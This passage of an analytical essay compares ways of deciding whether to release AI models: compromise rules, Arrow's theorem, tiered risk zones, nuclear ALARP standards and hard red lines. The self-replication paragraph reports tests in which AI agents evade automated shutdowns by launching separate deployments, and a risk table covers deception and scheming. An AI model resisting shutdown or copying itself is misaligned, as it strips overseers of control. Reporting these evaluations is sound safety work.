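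Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a moral parliament tool that lets users apply the idea to charitable projects. Donors can divide a budget among projects, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model cannot split that decision by percentage. The result for AI therefore depends more on whether there is a good compromise option.

### Which compromise people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer to add scores or multiply them. They recruited US adults through an online marketplace, with 102 people in each of four conditions. Participants imagined that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". The proposals would cut costs, waiting times or travel times, or lengthen lives. In one case, the proposals saved the groups these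 amounts per medical visit:

| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum, and the third has the highest product. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart showing the sums as areas, a chart showing the products as volumes, or both.

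| Charts shown | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

These figures come from 216 answers per condition in cases where the two rules disagreed. Random guessing would have matched each rule 33% of the time. The preference for the product was strongest among people who saw only the area chart, which was designed to favour the sum, so the charts probably did not cause it. The result for participants who saw no charts is less reliable, because only 42% of them chose the best proposal when both rules agreed on it.

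The product also did better than a rule that helps the worst-off group most and a sum with a penalty for inequality. But asking for a "compromise" may have favoured balanced proposals, and a different question might have produced more support for the sum. The groups' gains also had a common unit, such as dollars, so the experiment could not show how people would compare moral theories that lack one. In the release case, limited release has both the highest sum and the highest product on the original scores, so preferring the product to the sum would not change the decision.

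The choice of rule could matter for AI systems that weigh values. One such system, Value Kaleidoscope, lists values for and against an action and adds up their weights. Moore and colleagues estimate that multiplying would give a different answer in about 15% of its cases, compared with 0.7% of cases in the Moral Machine data on self-driving cars. They also gave the health proposals to GPT-4, which favoured multiplying even more strongly than people did. However, in the set with scores of 1, 51 and 101, it often failed to choose the best proposal when both rules agreed on which one that was.

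### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Groups often know only how their members rank the options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published conditions that a procedure for combining such rankings might have to meet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, they are:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a group ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
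- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- No single person's preferences always decide.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure can meet all five when there are at least three options and two people. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups rank the company's options from best to worst as follows:

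- general release, limited release, delay
- limited release, delay, general release
- delay, general release, limited release

The third group might think it unfair to give only some people access. One majority prefers general release to limited release, another prefers limited release to delay, and another prefers delay to general release. These preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The moral parliament can have the same problem if its delegates' preferences form a cycle.

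The theorem still allows good group decisions in particular cases. If the options can be placed on a line from most open to most cautious, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces no cycle. A group can also drop one of the theorem's conditions. The Borda rule violates the last one, as the two versions of limited release showed.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. A group can avoid it by grading the options or by measuring how strongly each person prefers one to another. Adding the scores meets Arrow's other conditions, but requires comparisons between people that he thought meaningless. A group that adds scores faces the same difficulty as the director who has to compare two moral scales.

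### Who chooses the views and the procedure

Whoever sets up one of these procedures can often determine the result. In the release case, a company that wants general release could make that the fallback, and a company that wants to delay could split the first view into two versions and then follow the favourite theory.

In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) describe a similar advantage in ordinary risk assessment. When people call a danger a "risk", those who consider it unacceptable often have to prove their case, and a project can continue during the analysis. This burden of proof has the same effect as making general release the fallback. They also warn that company ethics watchdogs can make an industry look careful while the danger remains.

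Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that developers using pluralist AI methods may collect many opinions but fix the categories, and the rule for combining answers, before the people affected have any say. In one two-year project, 30 community organisations helped train an image generator for public spaces. Participants produced 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and inclusivity, and the project collected 37,710 image comparisons. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the original more often than the reverse, but many judged the two equal. The training method had used majority votes to reduce the judgments to simple preferences, although a neutral answer may have meant that a picture could not show whether a place was safe.

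Smart and colleagues find that researchers working on aligning AI with human values hardly address whose values a system should follow, and increasingly use language models in place of human judges. This leaves people fewer chances to object.

Mushkani proposes giving affected people power over the procedure as well as a voice in it. They should be able to challenge the categories, the evidence and how the developer combines their answers, and to demand changes after the system is in use. Simplifying people's views can still be legitimate if developers explain their choices, record dissent and allow appeals. Mushkani offers a framework for checking these conditions but has not validated it as a way to score systems.

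For the release case, this would mean letting people outside the company contest the list of views, the scores and the fallback before anyone calculates a result. Experts surveyed in 2024 likewise thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Someone would still have to decide who counts as affected and who hears appeals, and a vote on those questions would need its own rules. Outsiders can therefore limit the company's power over the procedure, but some of the rules will always have to come from outside the procedure itself.

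## Do graded and pluralist methods work better than a single threshold?

A company could follow any of these procedures correctly and still decide worse than it would with a simple cut-off. To be worth the extra work, a method should pass five tests:

1. It changes some decisions for the better.
2. Different assessors who apply it to the same case reach the same answer.
3. It is hard to bend towards an answer that someone already wants.
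4. Outsiders can check the result.
5. It is fast enough to finish before the decision is due.

A single threshold based on something simple, such as training compute, can do well on the last four but tends to do badly on the first, because simple measures are poor guides to danger. Graded zones, which put at least one middle band between acceptable and unacceptable risk, are the best-established alternative. Most experience with them comes from industries other than AI.

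### Tolerable risk in nuclear regulation

Ziosi and colleagues report that UK nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. This standard is called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

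Suppose a new filter would cut the annual risk of death for each of 1,000 people near a plant from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000. Over 20 years, that would prevent 0.6 deaths on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the filter's safety benefit is worth £1.2 million. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator should buy it only if it costs less than that. If the regulator sets the point of gross disproportion at three times the benefit, the operator must buy the filter unless it costs more than £3.6 million.

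In the release case, a disproportion factor of three works like setting *w* to 3, which moves the cut-offs to about 0.017 and 0.10. The gross-disproportion test is therefore expected utility with deliberate extra weight on safety. The nuclear scheme adds an upper limit that applies whatever the benefits.

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* describes the British approach, in which operators submit a safety case that lists the hazards and explains why reducing the risk further would cost too much. The regulator judges each case individually, so the required reductions differ from plant to plant. American regulators rely more on numbers, and require operators to show that the chance of serious damage to the reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. The French limit for reactor failure is ten times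 stricter than the American one. A single number is easier to apply consistently, but the British test keeps operators under pressure to improve after they have met the limit.

An AI company could not simply copy the British figures, because a nuclear plant mainly endangers the people around it, whereas an engineered pandemic could reach everyone. If a model gave each of 8 billion people a 1 in a million chance of dying each year, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, yet each person's risk would be at the edge of "broadly acceptable". A limit for AI would have to cover total harm as well as the risk to each person.

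### Green, yellow and red zones for AI

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a three-zone scheme for advanced AI in 2025. A "red line" marks an intolerable outcome, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

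Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 models available by July 2025, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. None was in the red zone.

| Area of risk | Ratings in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | all green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | all green |
| Self-replication | mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
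| Deception and scheming | mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | mostly yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | yellow not ruled out for most models |

The last row shows the limits of adding a zone. The laboratory could not determine whether most models had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry, and said it needed more detailed work. OpenAI had the same difficulty with Astra at the boundary of its "Critical" level. A middle zone is useful for models known to pose moderate risk, but an assessor who does not know a model's risk may be just as unsure where to place it as with a single threshold.

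Ratings also go out of date quickly. All 18 models were green for cyberattacks in July 2025, and little more than a year later OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating. Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that scores models on a numerical index instead of placing them in zones. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not.

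Turning test results into a colour takes judgement too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update from the Shanghai laboratory, describes a new test of self-replication. An AI agent has to keep its own service running while an automated process keeps shutting down copies of it. Launching more copies in the same place helps only briefly, so the agent has to set up a separate deployment to succeed. Mistral's small model launched new copies in every run but never escaped the shutdowns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, launched copies in 70% of runs and escaped in 70%. Because the colours do not settle which behaviour matters more, an assessor worried about uncontrolled copying would rate Mistral's model as more dangerous, while one worried about evading shutdown would choose Claude.

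### When the middle zone disappears

The yellow zone depends on controls that a developer can keep in place, such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests. A developer loses those controls when it publishes a model's weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapt the three zones to open-weight models. Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework together.

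After an open model is published, its main remaining safeguard is its own training, which users can often undo with a small number of harmful examples. One capable team can strip the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers judge an open model by the worst version a well-resourced group could make of it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the more durable defences, but someone can still give the model that material later.

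In the release case, weaker controls would increase the harm that limited release risks and narrow the range of *p* in which it is the best option. At the current 200 points of harm, that range is 0.05 to 0.30. At 400 points, it would shrink to about 0.067 to 0.15. At 600 points, it would vanish, leaving a single cut-off at 0.10 between general release and delay.

For open models, Tse and colleagues use the yellow zone for steps taken before the weights are published, such as giving access to vetted researchers or releasing the model through the developer's own servers. Z.AI, for example, had security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gives a developer time to discover a problem while it can still act. Once the weights are public, only other people's defences can reduce the harm from a model that turns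 out to belong in the red zone.

### Tiers and margins in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, leaves more of the design to developers. Developers that sign the Code define tiers for each serious risk, mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one tier above the model's current level. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares the Code with companies' own policies, describes a requirement to set clear, measurable thresholds and explain how they guide decisions.

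The Code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, the tests missing some of its capabilities, and users getting around the safeguards. Suppose the company in the release case thinks its tests could understate *p* by half. It could halve its cut-offs, from 0.05 and 0.30 to 0.025 and 0.15. At an estimate of 0.08, it would still choose limited release.

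The margin is reasonable if the 0.08 estimate comes straight from the tests. If the company has already raised its estimate to allow for weak testing, adding the margin counts the same doubt twice. The company should write down what the estimate includes before choosing a margin. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the margin.

They also find that developers use thresholds differently. At Meta, crossing some thresholds stops a release, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI each successive threshold brings stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) included in its framework explicit decisions about whether risks are acceptable, and in April 2026 it added a lower capability tier to catch less extreme risks sooner. Large developers have thus been adding steps to their schemes. This shows that they find the steps useful, but not that their decisions have improved.

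### Whether decisions improve

The table shows how much a graded rule gains in the release case by listing the average value of four rules. The averages are for a company that learns the true value of *p* before it decides, with *w* equal to 1 and *p* between 0.02 and 0.20. In the first column of results, every value of *p* in that range is equally likely, and in the second, every doubling of *p* has equal weight.

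| Rule | Equal weight on values | Equal weight on doublings |
|---|---|---|
| General release below 0.10, delay above | 18 | 35 |
| Always limited release | 38 | 44 |
| General release below 0.05, limited release to 0.30, delay above | 40 | 50 |
| General release below 0.05, limited release above | 40 | 50 |

The graded rule does much better than a single threshold between general release and delay. But most of that gain comes from having limited release as an option, since a developer that always chose limited release would get most of it without estimating *p*. The last rule has only one threshold and does exactly as well as the graded rule, because *p* never reaches 0.30 in this range. A developer that wants better decisions should look for a good middle option before deciding how many thresholds to use.

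More categories can also make decisions worse. A risk matrix is a grid that rates each risk by its likelihood and severity. Tony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed in 2008 that such grids can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. For example, a grid might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, and rate a risk "low" if both scores are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is above 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is then "low", and its expected harm (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is "medium", but its expected harm is 0.035.

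A grid can make this error for many pairs of risks, not just rare ones at the edge of a cell. If the likelihood and severity of every risk add up to 0.75, all the "low" risks have an expected harm above 0.125 and all the "medium" ones are below it. The grid then ranks every low-medium pair backwards, and tossing a coin would be more accurate. The problem arises when more severe risks are less likely, as is often true of AI, where minor misuse is common and disasters are rare. Cox's result applies to grids in general, and a finer grid reduces the errors without removing them. An assessor who has numbers for likelihood and severity should multiply them instead of using a grid. Even so, the EU Code allows developers to report a risk as, for example, "unlikely" and "high" impact.

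Evidence from psychology and medicine favours fixed rules over unaided judgement, at least for prediction. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same things, such as a diagnosis or a patient's future behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts clearly won in only a small minority of studies. This supports any method that combines evidence in a fixed way, including a single threshold or a weighted sum. However, the researchers could build the formulas from past cases and check the predictions against what happened, whereas a developer has few past AI disasters to learn from.

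Healthcare has the most trials of structured help with making choices, as opposed to predictions. Decision aids for patients list the options and the chances of each outcome, and prompt patients to state what matters most to them. A Cochrane review of more than 100 randomised trials, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, found that patients who used these aids knew more about their options and had a more accurate idea of the risks than patients who received usual care. These results are encouraging for methods that make values explicit, but patients mostly choose for themselves, so the trials provide little evidence of how a company would weigh harm to strangers.

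Ziosi and colleagues say that the suitability of cost-benefit analysis, multi-criteria methods and Robust Decision Making for advanced AI is largely untested. Newer work has done little to change this. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried out a method for checking whether the people who approve a system understand the case for its safety. Decision-makers must show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and must list what they don't understand.

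The researchers worked through two cases. In one, a fictional robotics company wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people, and the agent might secretly pursue goals of its own. The other was the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because the uncertainty and the stakes are both high. They report that applying the method led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, which suggests that it can pass the first test. But only the researchers applied it, they did not compare it with a threshold, and they have not yet tried their tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

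### Agreement between assessors

Adding zones does not reliably make assessors agree more often. Suppose two assessors each pick a value of *p* independently from the defensible range, with every value equally likely. With a single line at 0.10, they reach different verdicts 49% of the time. With lines at 0.05 and 0.30, they disagree 28% of the time, because most of the range falls in the middle band. If each doubling of *p* is equally likely instead, they disagree 42% of the time with the single line and 48% with the two lines. The disagreement rate depends on how many estimates fall on each side of a line.

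The disagreements are less serious under the graded rule, though. With the single threshold, one assessor wants general release and the other wants delay. The assessors still disagree when there are two thresholds, but the choice is between general and limited release, and a board could settle it by starting with limited release.

People also interpret the words for the zones differently. David Budescu and colleagues asked readers to put numbers on phrases from the UN climate panel's reports, such as "very likely", which the panel defines as a probability above 90%. Many readers gave numbers outside the official ranges, even when they could look up the definitions. Two AI assessors who agree that a risk is "tolerable" may therefore have different levels of risk in mind. Using language models as judges does not remove the problem, since their ratings of neutrosophic responses also varied widely.

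Some graded schemes allow for disagreement by design. Tse and colleagues advise developers to base an overall judgement on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. The same model could then be acceptable one year and unacceptable another because defences had changed, which is sensible. But Tse and colleagues also expect organisations with different tolerances for risk to reach different conclusions about the same model. Someone who wants rival companies treated consistently will see that as a failure.

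### Room for manipulation

A method with more inputs gives a company more ways to reach the answer it wants. At the best estimate, limited release beats general release by 44 points to 20. Suppose a manager lowers *p* from 0.08 to 0.06, cuts the harm from a dangerous general release from 1,000 points to 900, and raises the benefit of general release from 100 to 105. General release now leads by 51 to 48. No single change would reverse the ranking, and each looks like an honest difference of opinion.

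A company can still manipulate a threshold on *p* by adjusting its estimate of *p*, though that is the only number it can adjust. If the cut-off is 0.05 and defensible estimates go as low as 0.02, a manager who wants general release can choose an estimate below the cut-off. Thresholds based on directly measured results are harder to manipulate, though companies can still exploit their definitions, as in the "risk hacking" that worries Gasiola and colleagues.

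A shifting baseline can do more damage than a biased estimate. Many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models. If each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases could be about 2.6 times the original level, even though every release passed. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the frog in slowly heated water. Coloured risk zones won't stop the drift if they move with the baseline, but a fixed limit on total risk would.

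Nuclear operators also have reasons to understate risk and can find plenty of arguments in the ALARP test, but someone else judges those arguments. Behrens and Özcan find that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies usually define acceptable risk, companies must prove they meet the standard, and outside inspectors check. AI developers mostly set their own standards and assess themselves. So the British experience is evidence for graded zones with a strong regulator, but much weaker evidence for letting a company grade its own work.

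### Checking and speed

Outsiders find even the current, simpler thresholds hard to check. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' capability thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one or to compare different companies' requirements. Independent testing can help. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI built its risk monitoring platform because developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent verification, and one-off outside tests do not track changes over time.

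With a graded method, an outsider must check the weighing as well as the measurements. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even if no person has understood them. A long written case may therefore reassure an auditor more than it should, whereas a test score at least comes from a procedure that someone can repeat.

Simple rules also have an advantage in speed. A company can compare a test score with a limit in minutes, while a regulator has to consider each ALARP case individually. Barrett and colleagues see pressure to move quickly as one of the main reasons that scrutiny is weakening. But once the company has *p*, *w* and the table of benefits and harms, it can work out the best option as fast as it can check a limit. Both methods have to wait for good evidence about the danger, and a threshold is faster only if its owner is willing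 to act on weaker evidence.

### The case for a single line

The best argument for a single threshold is that, whatever its accuracy, a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to excuse a release afterwards. A graded method gives the company a respectable way to argue that this case is different. Customers, staff and regulators will also notice if the company goes back on a limit it has announced.

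A shared limit also helps competitors coordinate. Each company may be willing to stop if the others do, but they need to agree on what counts as stopping. That is easier with one clear limit than with a formula in which each company chooses its own weights. Anterola and colleagues warn that without common minimum thresholds, uneven safeguards could lead to a race to the bottom. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Jackson and colleagues cite, asks governments for a binding agreement on such limits by the end of 2026. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

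However, companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary red lines. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic did in its 2026 policy. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". A defender of single lines can reply that people noticed the retreat because the original promises were clear. That clarity is a real advantage, but it did not stop the companies from retreating. A line commits a company only if breaking it would be worse for the company than keeping it, and that requires a regulator, a contract or a treaty.

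### A hard limit around a graded zone

A single threshold can be combined with a graded method. The British nuclear scheme already does this by setting a limit that no benefit can override and considering costs in the zone below it. The red zone in the Shanghai scheme has the same purpose as the British limit.

In the release case, the combination sacrifices little expected value. Suppose the company promises never to accept more than 50 points of expected harm, and otherwise picks the option with the highest expected value. As before, the limit changes the decision only when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.30, where the company must delay instead of choosing limited release and loses at most 10 points. In return, the company can no longer justify a very dangerous release by raising its estimate of the benefits.

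The limit would fail if the estimate of *p* were too low. If the company halved its figure to 0.04, general release would appear to bring only 40 points of expected harm, which is within the limit. The graded calculation would also favour general release, by 60 points to 52. Both parts of the rule use the same estimate, so someone other than the company should produce it, or at least check it.

Adding a middle zone doesn't remove edges either, since a single threshold has one and a three-zone scheme has two. How much an edge matters depends on how different the actions on each side are. At a single threshold of 0.10, between general release and delay, an error of 0.01 in *p* that puts the company on the wrong side loses up to 10 points compared with the other action. In the three-zone scheme, the same error loses up to 8 points at 0.05, between general and limited release, and up to 2 points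 at 0.30, between limited release and delay.

Regulators can make the limits less abrupt still by increasing the demands gradually within the middle zone. For example, they could raise the disproportion factor from 1 near the lower limit to 10 near the upper one, so that two plants with almost the same risk would face almost the same requirements. The upper limit would remain abrupt. An operator could still argue that a filter costs too much if the plant's risk were just under 1 in 10,000, but not if it were just above, even though no measurement could distinguish the two risks.
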